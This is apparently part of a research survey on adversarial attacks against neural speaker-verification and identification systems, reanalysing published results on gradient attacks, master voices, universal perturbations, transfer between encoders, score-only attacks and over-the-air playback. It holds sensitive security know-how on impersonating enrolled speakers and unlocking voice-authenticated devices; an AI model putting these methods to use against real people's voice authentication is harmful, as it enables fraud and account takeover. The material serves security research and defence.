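In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (2018), Kreuk, Adi and colleagues attacked a recurrent network for text-dependent verification, in which speakers say set phrases. They knew of no earlier attack of this kind on speaker verification. The network turned a test recording's similarity to the claimed speaker's centroid into a probability. They trained four models, one for each combination of two speech collections (YOHO and NTIMIT) and two kinds of acoustic features, then applied the fast gradient sign method to the test recording's features. Accuracy fell from 82–88 per cent to 10–38 per cent, and false-acceptance rates rose from 1–11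 per cent to 70–95 per cent.

Listeners could hardly tell the perturbed versions from the unperturbed ones. In a matching test with 50 pairs and eight listeners per pair, they answered correctly 54 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance with 400 answers. But the researchers had rebuilt both waveforms in each pair from spectrograms, so the test is weak evidence of how a perturbed file compares with an untouched recording. The white-box results also come from feeding altered features straight into the network. Each frame lasted 64 milliseconds and a new one started every 4 milliseconds, so every moment of sound contributed to 16 frames. Changing these overlapping frames independently will usually produce features that don't correspond to any waveform.

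In *x-Vectors Meet Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Zhang and Dehak (2020) tested three x-vector architectures with the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All three were highly vulnerable, even at signal-to-noise ratios of 30 to 60 decibels. In a survey, Kamel and colleagues report that iterative attacks by Joshi and colleagues brought identification accuracy close to zero while changing each sample by at most 0.001. The survey also describes a 2020 x-vector attack that accounted for room echoes. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time in digital simulations but only 50 per cent through a loudspeaker.

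In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati and colleagues altered the waveform directly to attack a small convolutional network that identified 251 LibriSpeech speakers with 94 per cent accuracy. With changes limited to 0.002 per sample, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 25 per cent, a Carlini-Wagner attack to 2 per cent, and 100 steps of projected gradient descent to zero. All three attacks were untargeted. Projected gradient descent still reduced accuracy to zero at about 40 decibels, where the altered recordings scored above 4 out of 4.5 on an automatic measure of speech quality. The test recordings came from speakers in the training set, so unfamiliar voices can't explain the result.

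A larger budget made the one-step method slightly less effective, probably because the step overshot. The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the Euclidean norm also reduced accuracy to zero, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 75 decibels. Judging from the study's other ratios, that is an average change of about 0.000011 per sample, or just over a third of one 16-bit level. Saving the result as a 16-bit file would restore every sample that had moved by less than half a level, which might undo much of the attack.

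### ECAPA-TDNN and recent ResNets

ECAPA-TDNN and deeper ResNets have since replaced the encoders in these experiments, but they also fail against iterative attacks. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) introduces an attack that alters a recording inside a neural audio codec, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound. On LibriSpeech, where ECAPA-TDNN had an accuracy of 99.66 per cent, the untargeted codec attack succeeded every time. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 99.95 per cent of the time and projected gradient descent 99.60 per cent. The fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step, succeeded 9.32 per cent of the time, so testing with it alone would have made ECAPA-TDNN look fairly secure.

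In *MDD*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested impersonation by perturbing 1,000 recordings from the VoxCeleb1 test set with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. They compared the scores of the perturbed impostor recordings with those of unaltered genuine recordings. ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate rose from 1.4 to 73.2 per cent.

An equal error rate above 50 per cent means impostors tend to score higher than genuine speakers. Here, 73.2 per cent of the perturbed impostors score above the threshold where the two error rates are equal, and the same share of genuine recordings score below it. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen perturbed impostor would score higher than a randomly chosen genuine recording about 81 per cent of the time.

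In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of figures from attacks on four undefended encoders, which served as baselines for a defence. They used 4,000 pairs of VoxCeleb1 recordings, half of them from the same speaker. One attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method that accumulates gradients over many steps, changed each sample by one unit per step, up to a limit of 30. The paper doesn't name the unit, but 16-bit levels fit the results. Thirty levels is a change of 0.0009 when full scale is 1, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels for speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05. The average ratios they measured were above 30 decibels.

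On that reading, the equal error rates (in per cent) were as follows:

| Steps | Largest possible change (16-bit levels) | ECAPA-TDNN | CAM++ | ResNet, 221 layers | SimAMResNet, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.90 | 11.00 | 9.50 | 7.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 26.70 | 23.80 | 21.90 | 17.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 46.40 | 41.80 | 42.50 | 34.10 |
| 50 | 30 | 69.35 | 65.20 | 69.95 | 57.45 |
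| 200 | 30 | 81.20 | 80.35 | 86.65 | 79.40 |

The paper describes all the attacks as impersonation, so the genuine recordings were presumably unaltered, as in the 2025 experiment. Two versions of projected gradient descent gave similar results, with equal error rates of 79 to 87 per cent after 200 steps.

Because the perturbation can grow by only one level per step, the first few rows also show the effect of the budget. With small budgets, the encoders that made fewer errors on natural speech also did better under attack. SimAMResNet made about a sixth as many errors as ECAPA-TDNN on natural speech. Interpolating between the rows suggests that an attacker needed a perturbation about 1.5 times as large, a difference of 3 decibels, to reach the same error rate on SimAMResNet. This small advantage may not come from clustering alone, since SimAMResNet also has more parameters and different training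 data. After 200 steps the advantage had almost disappeared, and the 221-layer ResNet, which had the second-lowest error rate on natural speech, did worst.

These rates probably understate the danger to a system in use. The equal error rate under attack is measured at a threshold raised until the system rejects the same share of genuine recordings as it accepts of impostors. A system that keeps its ordinary, lower threshold would accept at least that share of the perturbed impostors, and probably more. A very strict threshold wouldn't help much. After five steps, ECAPA-TDNN's minimum detection cost had risen from 0.101 to 0.996, and a system that rejects everyone normally scores 1.

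### Objectives in embedding space

In verification, the attacker only has to lower a recording's similarity to its own speaker A or raise its similarity to the target B. In identification, B's similarity score $S_B$ has to be higher than every other speaker's, so the usual objective is to increase

$$S_B - \max_{k \ne B} S_k.$$

At the start, the highest competing score is normally A's, so this objective already pushes the embedding away from A as well as pulling it towards B.

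Yao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification*, added a separate push away from the source. They trained a network to generate the perturbation in one pass, using a loss that includes

$$\lambda_s\Bigl(\max_{k \ne B} S_k - S_B\Bigr) + \lambda_a \cos\bigl(f(x), f(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

The second term, called the angular loss, falls as the angle between the perturbed and original embeddings grows. The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_a$ balance the two terms, and other terms keep the perturbation faint.

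The angular loss made little difference to targeted success. With 1,211 enrolled speakers, the success rate was 97.3 per cent with the loss and 96.8 per cent without it. With five enrolled speakers, the rates were 98.0 and 96.9 per cent. The 0.5-point difference for 1,211 speakers is about 30 of some 6,000 test recordings and could easily come from variation between training runs.

The effect is small partly because, while an embedding moves along the arc from A to B, turning away from A and turning towards B are the same movement. The two terms have different effects only when the embedding leaves the arc. The angular loss also provides no direction at the start, because the similarity between an unperturbed embedding and itself is 1, its maximum, and the gradient is therefore zero. An attacker using only this term would have to start with a small random change.

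A mask that concentrates the perturbation in the parts of the recording that most affect the decision was more useful. With 1,211 speakers, it raised the success rate from 95.1 to 97.3 per cent and made the perturbation 3.5 decibels fainter.

### How the aim and the target affect the budget

Yao and colleagues attacked Fast ResNet-34, a small ResNet that they trained with AAM-softmax. The network had an equal error rate of 2.34 per cent. They compared their method with existing ones in closed-set identification among 1,211 speakers and open-set identification among five. The figures below are the percentages of recordings that the system identified as the target speaker. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign method, here for ten steps.

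| Attack | Setting $\varepsilon$ | Closed set | Open set | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.001 | 5.4% | 15.6% | 41 dB |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.01 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 21 dB |
| Basic iterative | 0.001 | 63.7% | 77.9% | 43 dB |
| Basic iterative | 0.005 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 32 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | none | 52.9% | 93.7% | 64 dB |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.05 | 97.3% | 98.0% | 39 dB |

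The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded much more often in the open set than in the closed set at the same signal-to-noise ratio. In the open set, the target speaker's score had to exceed a threshold and be higher than the scores of four other speakers, while in the closed set it had to be higher than those of 1,210. Enrolling more people shrinks the identification cells, which makes it easier to push a recording out of its own cell but harder to move it into a particular one. However, the two settings also used different recordings and targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of speakers. The five open-set speakers came from the encoder's training data, so their clusters should have been especially tight, yet nearly every attempt with the stronger iterative attack succeeded.

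Kamel and colleagues and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) both describe targeted attacks as harder than untargeted ones. The Carlini-Wagner results are consistent with this. Jati and colleagues' untargeted attack always succeeded at 75 decibels, while Yao and colleagues' targeted attack on the closed set succeeded about half the time at 64 decibels, even though its perturbation was about 3.5 times as large relative to the speech. But the encoders and speakers also differed, so targeting may account for only part of the gap. Settling the question would require running both kinds of attack on the same recordings and encoder, with the same number of steps.

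A target of the same gender or with a similar voice should need a smaller perturbation, but neither Yao and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues break down their results by gender or by the speakers' initial similarity. Yao and colleagues also appear to have used only one randomly chosen target in each setting, so their results don't measure how much targets differ.

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) reports the effect of similarity, but for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants examples in the training data so that a trigger sound later makes the system recognise a chosen person. Success depended strongly on how similar the enrolled speaker was to the speaker used in training. The success rate exceeded 90 per cent for several speakers with similarities above 0.80, but was low in an experiment where similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. Some very similar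 pairs still resisted the attack. The same pattern may not hold for perturbations, because local sensitivity matters as well as distance.

### Attacks aimed at the transcript

In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered VCTK recordings to make DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, transcribe them as chosen phrases. The attack's objective did not include speaker recognition, but the researchers also measured how far the recordings' speaker embeddings drifted in ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet.

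For each phrase, they compared every perturbed recording with its own original and with recordings of other speakers. The match rate is the share of perturbed recordings that still matched their originals at a threshold accepting 0.1 per cent of different-speaker pairs. The table gives the match rate, d-prime and number of characters, including spaces, for eight of the 16 phrases.

| Target phrase | Characters | d-prime, ECAPA-TDNN | Match rate, ECAPA-TDNN | Match rate, ResNet |
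|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 3 | 9.68 | 100% | 100% |
| "open the door" | 13 | 9.11 | 100% | 100% |
| "do go big bag dig" | 17 | 8.44 | 100% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 23 | 5.59 | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 26 | 7.46 | 99.1% | 100% |
| "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" | 34 | 4.75 | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 44 | 4.80 | 90.8% | 98.2% |
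| A 19-word sentence about a wizard | 108 | 3.07 | 44.4% | 71.6% |

Dar and colleagues conclude that phonetic content strongly influences drift. They report more drift for phrases rich in fricatives, such as "s" and "sh", and affricates, such as "j", and less for phrases rich in vowels. But their evidence doesn't isolate an effect of particular sounds. Across the ten phrases with published scores, length alone predicts the order of ECAPA-TDNN's d-primes almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between number of characters and d-prime. The phrases about emergency services and sea fish are also similar in length and both full of fricatives, yet their d-primes differ by almost two.

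The perturbations were also louder for the harder phrases. Average signal-to-noise ratios ranged from about 40 decibels down to about 15, where a listener would easily hear the noise. Dar and colleagues do not compare the perturbations with random noise at the same ratios, so any noise that loud might cause some of the drift. The longest phrases also have fewer results. One has only 47 perturbed recordings and 2,162 different-speaker pairs, so its 0.1 per cent threshold depends on the two highest-scoring pairs.

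Even so, the drift at the longest phrases is considerable. Matching a recording with an altered copy of itself is much easier than matching two recordings from different days, and without a perturbation the similarity would be exactly 1. Dar and colleagues interpret the lower d-prime as movement towards other speakers, but drift away from the original doesn't by itself show impersonation, and they didn't test whether the system would accept a perturbed recording as any particular person.

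### Budgets that cannot be compared

Kreuk and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 to 0.3 on acoustic features, while Jati and colleagues used 0.002 on the waveform. Bai and colleagues did not report a perturbation size for their 2025 experiment. Yao and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, but it multiplies a masked signal, so their perturbation was fainter than the fast gradient sign method's at 0.002.

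At the same limit of 0.002 per sample, the fast gradient sign method had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels in Jati and colleagues' experiment and 35 in Yao and colleagues', presumably because the speech was louder in the second. The number of steps also matters. Bai and colleagues' attack on ECAPA-TDNN reached its limit of 30 by the 50th step, but continuing to 200 steps still raised the equal error rate from 69 to 81 per cent.

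Studies also define success differently, as a wrong answer among 251 speakers, the right target among 1,211, or a similarity above a threshold. Kamel and colleagues acknowledge that the results in their survey come from different datasets, models and metrics. *SVeritas* (2025), a benchmark for speaker verification, includes adversarial attacks alongside noise, codecs and ageing voices, which should make some future results easier to compare.

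### Where the embedding lands and how small the perturbation can be

A high success rate means the attacker can reach the target region from most starting points, but the perturbed embedding could be just inside the boundary or deep within the cluster. The Carlini-Wagner attack is likely to leave it near the boundary, while projected gradient descent keeps raising the similarity for as many steps as the attacker allows.

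The equal error rates above 50 per cent are among the few published clues to where perturbed embeddings land. They suggest that many perturbed impostors end up closer to the enrolled recording than the speaker's other recordings do. They may not be at the centre of the speaker's cluster, because each trial used a single enrolment recording and the attacker probably optimised against that same recording. Comparing the perturbed recording with the target's other recordings would show whether it resembles the speaker in general or only the enrolled recording.

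Success rates at a fixed budget also don't show how small a perturbation would have been enough. The Carlini-Wagner attack comes closest to measuring this. In Yao and colleagues' open-set test, its average perturbation was about 0.000074 per sample, or two and a half 16-bit levels. If a typical impostor's embedding had to turn 13.6 degrees, like the example impostor at 80 degrees, the encoder's average sensitivity along the way would be about 180 degrees per 0.001 of change. That would be more than four times the sensitivity of the steeper encoder in the example.

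Over three seconds of speech, that perturbation would have a Euclidean norm of 0.016. Korzh and colleagues plotted certified accuracy only up to about 0.004, while their Pyannote encoder withstood much larger perturbations in attack tests. The Carlini-Wagner result comes from a different encoder without smoothing, so we can't tell from it how much their attacks missed. But it shows that the smallest successful perturbation can be much closer to the certified radii than those tests suggest.

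## One recording for many speakers, and transfer to other encoders

The attacks described so far need a chosen victim and usually the encoder's weights. Someone who finds a locked phone knows neither the owner nor the weights. They would not need to know the owner if one recording matched many enrolled speakers, and they would not need the weights if a perturbation made for another encoder also worked on the phone's.

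### How many speakers one embedding can match

Verification caps can overlap, so one embedding can lie in several of them. Suppose $k$ speakers have centroids of length one, and every pair of centroids has a cosine of $r$. The sum of the centroids has a squared length of $k + k(k-1)r$, and its dot product with each centroid is $1+(k-1)r$. The cosine between the average direction and each centroid is therefore

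$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}.$$

For ten centroids at right angles, this cosine is 0.32. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would accept an embedding in that direction as any of the ten speakers, and this would work for up to eleven speakers. If $r$ is 0.1, the cosine falls as speakers are added but stays above 0.316, so the same system would accept the embedding as every speaker, however many there are.

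The formula also gives an upper limit for unevenly spaced centroids. An embedding with a similarity of at least $\tau$ to all $k$ centroids has a dot product of at least $k\tau$ with their sum, so the sum must be at least that long. This requires an average cosine between the centroids of at least

$$\frac{k\tau^2 - 1}{k-1},$$

which is close to $\tau^2$ for a large group. With a threshold of 0.4, the limit is 0.16, or an angle of 81 degrees. Keeping speakers from matching one another takes much less separation. If every pair of centroids is 70 degrees apart, none lies inside another speaker's 66-degree cap, yet the average direction has a cosine of at least 0.58 with all of them.

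This calculation is idealised because it assumes that an attacker can choose any embedding. In practice, an attacker can reach only the embeddings that the encoder produces from some waveform, and the average direction may not be one of them. An attacker who must stay close to an existing recording can reach even fewer.

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, calculated what share of the people who could fit on the sphere a single face embedding could match, assuming that no two people match each other. With their example threshold, the share was 12.5 per cent in two dimensions and 7.5 per cent in three. Extrapolating from results for three to ten dimensions, they concluded that the share becomes negligible in the hundreds of dimensions that encoders use. But they assumed that people fill the whole sphere. If all the embeddings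 lie in a narrow cone, the cone's centre can be close to every one of them in any number of dimensions.

### Master voices

In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) tried to make such recordings, which they call master voices. The term "dictionary attack" comes from password guessing, where an attacker tries the most likely passwords on every account.

They trained four encoders on 5,205 VoxCeleb speakers with a plain softmax loss. Three are convolutional networks that take spectrograms (VGGVox, ResNet-50 and Thin ResNet), and the fourth is an x-vector network. They used two other groups of 1,000 speakers, half of them women, as a proxy population for computing the attack and a test population for measuring it. Each test speaker enrolled with ten recordings, which the system usually averaged into a centroid.

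The attack starts from a seed, a random 2.58-second clip by someone of the gender under attack. It then changes the clip to raise its average similarity to the proxy population's recordings:

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\bigl(f(x), e_i\bigr), \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \lambda \nabla_x \mathcal{S}(x^t).$$

Here $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the proxy embeddings, $\lambda$ is the step size, and the attack rescales the gradient before each step. For embeddings of length one, the average similarity equals the dot product of $f(x)$ with the average of the $e_i$, so the attack moves the clip's embedding towards the population's average direction. It doesn't require the system's threshold.

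The table shows the average percentage of same-gender test speakers that 100 seeds and the resulting master voices matched on VGGVox. The system compared each clip with a centroid.

| Threshold | Women, seeds | Women, master voices | Men, seeds | Men, master voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, set for centroids | 2.4% | 69.5% | 0.4% | 38.0% |
| 1% false alarms, set for single recordings | 6.9% | 84.7% | 1.6% | 63.3% |
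| Equal error rate | 32.3% | 96.7% | 13.0% | 97.1% |

At the strictest threshold, one altered clip matched 69 per cent of women or 38 per cent of men on average, although none of their recordings were used to compute it. When listeners could hear the distortion, it sounded like a modulated hiss that left the words and the apparent speaker unchanged. Marras and colleagues measured the distortion with an automatic speech-quality score, so we can't directly compare their distortion budget with the signal-to-noise ratios of other attacks.

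Systems that allow several attempts are more vulnerable. The researchers also chose sets of five master voices, picking each new one to match speakers the earlier ones had missed. These sets generally matched more people than the five best recordings chosen independently.

VGGVox's strict threshold was a cosine of 0.859. By the formula above, one embedding can match 347 of 500 women at that threshold only if those 347 women's centroids have an average cosine of at least 0.74 with one another, so they must lie in a small part of the sphere. Ordinary impostor scores also suggest that VGGVox places different speakers close together. About 11.3 per cent of these scores exceeded 0.775 and 1 per cent exceeded 0.859, which implies an average of about 0.68 if the scores follow a bell curve.

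Separation matters far more when one recording targets many speakers than when it targets one. If a large population of speakers filled the sphere evenly, every embedding would match about the same share of them, so at a threshold that accepts 1 per cent of impostors, any master voice would match about 1 per cent of speakers. A master voice can do better only where speakers crowd together. Kato found crowded groups of natural voices but little evidence of individual hubs, whereas a master voice is in effect an artificial hub.

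The 69 per cent may not apply to current encoders. VGGVox had an equal error rate of 11.8 per cent on pairs of short clips, and its training loss had no margin. At the threshold of 0.475 that *From Voiceprints to User Entities* used for ECAPA-TDNN, a master voice could match a large group of speakers only if the average cosine between their centroids was about 0.23 or more. Effective dimensionality doesn't show whether it is, because it measures the centroids' spread around their mean, not the mean's distance from the origin. Marras and colleagues list ECAPA-TDNN among the newer encoders that still need testing.

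Subtracting the population's average embedding before each comparison would remove a direction shared by everyone. Crowded groups would remain, though, and an attacker could still aim a master voice at one of them. Marras and colleagues suggest instead comparing each incoming recording with a background population to see whether it matches suspiciously many people.

### Why women were easier to match

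Marras and colleagues found that women's recordings tended to be more similar on average to other people's recordings than men's were. If a system used one threshold for everyone, women would be easier to impersonate even without an attack, and the seed results are consistent with this.

The table allows a rough test of whether this closer packing also explains the difference between the master voices. At the strictest threshold, women's seeds matched 2.4 per cent of women and the master voices matched 69.5 per cent. At the next threshold, men's seeds matched 1.6 per cent of men and the master voices matched 63.3 per cent. Comparing women and men at these similar seed rates shrinks the gap from 31.5 percentage points to about six. At the loosest threshold, the gap disappears. We would expect this if the attack works about equally well on both groups but the women's centroids lie closer together.

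Packing therefore probably explains most of the difference on VGGVox. But the rows also differ in how loose the threshold is, so a better test would be to repeat the attack with separate thresholds for women and men.

The reason the encoder places women's embeddings closer together is less clear. Men made up 64 per cent of its training speakers, but Marras and colleagues cite research that found gender balance only weakly affects overall error rates, and they consider the cause unknown. Kato's results suggest that the cause lies in training rather than in women's voices themselves, since ECAPA-TDNN's disadvantage for women disappeared in the version trained on voice actors.

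### Crafted noise and cloned voices

Marras and colleagues also ran the attack on two other representations of speech. In one version, they altered the spectrogram and then converted it back into sound. When the system compared the result with each of a speaker's ten recordings and took the best score, the altered spectrograms matched 67.9 per cent of women, but the converted audio matched only 28.1 per cent. Much of the apparent success thus came from spectrograms that the conversion could not reproduce as audio.

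Another version of the attack used a voice-cloning system, which generates speech from a text and a vector of 256 numbers describing the speaker. The attack changed only this vector, so it produced a new synthetic voice with no crafted noise. This version doesn't need the cloning system's gradients.

The table compares master voices computed against VGGVox when the researchers tested them on all four encoders. It gives the percentage of women matched.

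| Recording | VGGVox | ResNet-50 | Thin ResNet | x-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural seed, VoxCeleb | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Altered waveform, VoxCeleb | 89.6% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Cloned seed, VoxCeleb | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Cloned master voice, VoxCeleb | 27.4% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| Cloned seed, LibriSpeech | 5.2% | 4.1% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Cloned master voice, LibriSpeech | 38.5% | 19.0% | 29.9% | 12.9% |

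The altered waveforms worked extremely well on VGGVox but did hardly better than their seeds on the other encoders. The cloned voices were less effective on VGGVox but transferred to all the others. The LibriSpeech figures are less precise because they come from only about 50 women.

Transfer was weaker in other cases. Cloned men's voices computed against VGGVox on VoxCeleb matched 0.9 per cent of men on the x-vector encoder, while their seeds matched 4.2 per cent. Cloned women's voices computed against the x-vector encoder matched 72.5 per cent of women on that encoder but at most 7.6 per cent on the other three.

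Marras and colleagues suspect two causes. First, speakers are probably unevenly distributed in embedding space, so some voice characteristics resemble those of many people at once, and these characteristics are partly the same across encoders. Second, encoders respond strongly to noise-like patterns that depend on the particular network. The table fits this explanation. An embedding in a crowded region can match many people, but the altered waveforms reached such a region through VGGVox's own local sensitivity. If they had acquired a voice that is typical for all encoders, they should have transferred as the cloned voices did.

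Master faces depend on the encoder in a similar way. Terhörst and colleagues took images that earlier researchers had optimised against older face recognition models and tested them on six newer ones. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, the images matched between 0.01 and 0.31 per cent of people, compared with the 17 to 22 per cent that the earlier researchers had reported for the models they attacked. Terhörst and colleagues tested only transfer and did not optimise new faces against the newer models, so those models may still have master faces of their own.

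### One perturbation for many recordings

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to many different recordings. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) describes a network that turns random numbers into such patterns, so many of them can work against a single encoder. In *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), Xie, Shi and colleagues designed a pattern to make any enrolled speaker's voice pass for a chosen target's. Because the attacker prepares the pattern in advance, launching the attack was 100 times as fast as computing a new perturbation for each recording.

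Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, made a more limited universal perturbation. It works for only one attacker and one target, but with any words, so it would defeat a system that asks the user to read out random numbers. For each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers, they optimised a perturbation on 15 of the speaker's recordings and tested it on the rest. The encoder was a ResNet with an equal error rate of 1.36 per cent.

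With a target of the same gender, 98.65 per cent of the test recordings passed as the target, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.7 decibels. With a target of the other gender, 96.40 per cent passed at 22.3 decibels, and the optimisation took about twice as many steps. These differences suggest that a target of the same gender is slightly easier to reach.

These patterns work much like the constructed pattern $u$, which turned every embedding towards speaker B. They show that a real encoder can respond similarly to one pattern across many recordings. But a universal pattern has to be louder. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.03 per sample, six times the limit at which Yao and colleagues' iterative attack on individual recordings almost always succeeded. The two studies used different encoders and targets, but the gap suggests that much of an encoder's sensitivity is specific to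 each recording.

### Do different encoders share weaknesses?

In *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector Based Speaker Verification Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019) tested transfer between very different systems by computing one-step perturbations on i-vector systems and applying them to an x-vector system. The i-vector method, which preceded neural embeddings, compares a recording's acoustic features with a statistical model of general speech and condenses the differences into a vector, here of 400 numbers. The researchers altered impostor recordings to raise their scores and genuine recordings to lower them.

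The x-vector system's equal error rates are below, in per cent. The budget limits the change to the acoustic features.

| Source of the perturbation | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector, same features as the x-vector system | 6.62 | 14.06 | 57.43 | 74.32 | 60.85 | 54.07 |
| i-vector, different features | 6.62 | 9.49 | 25.47 | 37.51 | 43.89 | 48.48 |

Random noise that drowned out the speech would make the scores uninformative and push the equal error rate towards 50 per cent. A rate of 74 per cent therefore shows that the perturbation moved embeddings in the intended directions. When the features differed, the rate never exceeded 50 per cent, but false acceptances still rose by about 30 percentage points, which noise alone would be unlikely to cause.

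An i-vector system has no neural network and no loss that pulls speakers into clusters, so the transfer suggests that some weaknesses come from the acoustic features or from speech itself. The attack seems to transfer better when both systems use the same features, but the comparison isn't fair. The researchers fed the altered features directly to the x-vector system when it used the same features, but otherwise had to convert them into audio first, and that conversion probably weakened the attack.

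Transferred attacks also needed much larger perturbations than white-box attacks. At a budget of 1, attacking the i-vector systems directly raised their equal error rates to 98 per cent or more. Eight listeners couldn't reliably tell recordings perturbed at that budget from the originals, and only 51.5 per cent of their answers were correct. But the transferred attacks became strong only at budgets of 5 and above, which the listening test didn't cover.

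*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* gives more recent figures, based on 5,669 pairs of different speakers reading audiobooks. The perturbations are meant to make one speaker pass as the other. They are computed with up to 20 steps of projected gradient descent and limited to 0.01 per sample. The table's rows show the encoder used to compute the perturbations, and its columns show the encoder attacked. RawNet3 processes the raw waveform, while the other three encoders use the same kind of acoustic features.

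| Computed on | RawNet3 | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet | x-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 100% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 72.0% | 100% | 49.1% | 78.2% |
| ResNet | 36.9% | 41.8% | 100% | 62.4% |
| x-vector | 51.1% | 56.7% | 45.1% | 100% |
| The other three together | 88.9% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 88.2% |

All four encoders have equal error rates of about 1 or 2 per cent on ordinary speech, so being accurate there didn't prevent transfer. Using three encoders together was more effective than using any single one, probably because it favours patterns that several encoders respond to.

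Perturbations from ECAPA-TDNN fooled RawNet3 72 per cent of the time, but those from RawNet3 fooled ECAPA-TDNN only 14.3 per cent of the time. This asymmetry may be partly because the attack stops as soon as the source encoder accepts the recording, so an encoder that is easy to fool produces faint perturbations that have little effect on other encoders. Running every attack for the full 20 steps would show how much of the asymmetry remains, and would probably raise the transfer rates.

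The altered master voices, by contrast, barely transferred, even between encoders that all used spectrograms. The pairwise attack targeted a recording of a real person, whom each encoder had learned to distinguish from others, while the master voices targeted the average of a population. The encoders, budgets and thresholds also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

Perturbations may also transfer more easily between encoders that share pretraining. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong association between transfer and shared pretraining in deepfake detectors. If the same holds for speaker encoders, an attacker could prepare perturbations on the public WavLM weights and use them against systems built on those weights. The need for transfer also limits perturbations meant to protect a recording from voice cloning,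 since the speaker can't know which encoder the cloner will use.

### Attacks that use only scores

An attacker without a suitable encoder can still estimate gradients if the system returns its similarity scores. The attacker submits pairs of slightly altered recordings, adding a random pattern $z_i$ to one and subtracting it from the other, and gives more weight to the patterns that change the score most:

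$$\nabla s(x) \approx \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl[s(x+\sigma z_i) - s(x-\sigma z_i)\bigr]\,z_i.$$

FakeBob, a score-based attack on speaker recognition, uses estimates of this kind to move towards the target. It doesn't need a recording of the victim. According to Marras and colleagues, it had a high success rate in a practical setting, though on a small dataset.

The estimates are poor because a waveform has so many samples. Marras and colleagues used the same method for a black-box version of their attack, with 100 random patterns per estimate. For a clip of 41,280 samples, such an estimate typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with the true gradient, so nearly all of each step is random noise. The attack still produced master voices that matched 59 per cent of speakers on VGGVox, compared with 85 per cent for the white-box attack at similar distortion.

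Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that FakeBob needs at least 10,000 queries. They train a model that turns speaker embeddings into speech, so they can search embedding space instead of waveforms and test a chosen direction with each query. The version of their attack that estimates gradients needs about 500 queries. A second version needs only 50 and succeeded up to 91.65 per cent of the time.

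The second version uses projection. If the attacker knows the embeddings of 50 submitted recordings, each returned cosine gives one linear equation for the victim's centroid. If those embeddings are at right angles in 192 dimensions and the centroid points in a random direction, the cosine between the solution and the centroid is typically $\sqrt{50/192}$, or 0.51, which would pass a threshold of 0.4. In practice, the attacker knows the embeddings only from their own encoder, so success depends on how closely its geometry matches that of the victim's encoder. Spreading speakers farther apart wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker can estimate the centroid from the scores however the other speakers are arranged. The attack synthesises new speech, so it doesn't measure how faint a perturbation of an existing recording could be.

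### Through the air

Many systems listen through a microphone, so the attacker has to play the recording aloud. Loudspeakers, echoes and background noise can then distort or mask the perturbation, and Kamel and colleagues conclude that such attacks often fail. In Marras and colleagues' tests on VGGVox, the altered waveforms succeeded against 89.6 per cent of women without playback, but only 9.3 per cent with simulated playback. When the optimisation also simulated playback, the figure rose to 39.2 per cent with playback but fell to 36.1 per cent without it.

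Zhang and colleagues included room echoes when they optimised their universal perturbation, then tested it in a meeting room. The attacker spoke normally, 1.7 metres from a microphone, while a nearby laptop played the perturbation. Two men took turns impersonating each other, and every attempt succeeded, while random noise with the same maximum size never worked. This shows the method can work in a real room, but two speakers are too few to estimate a success rate.

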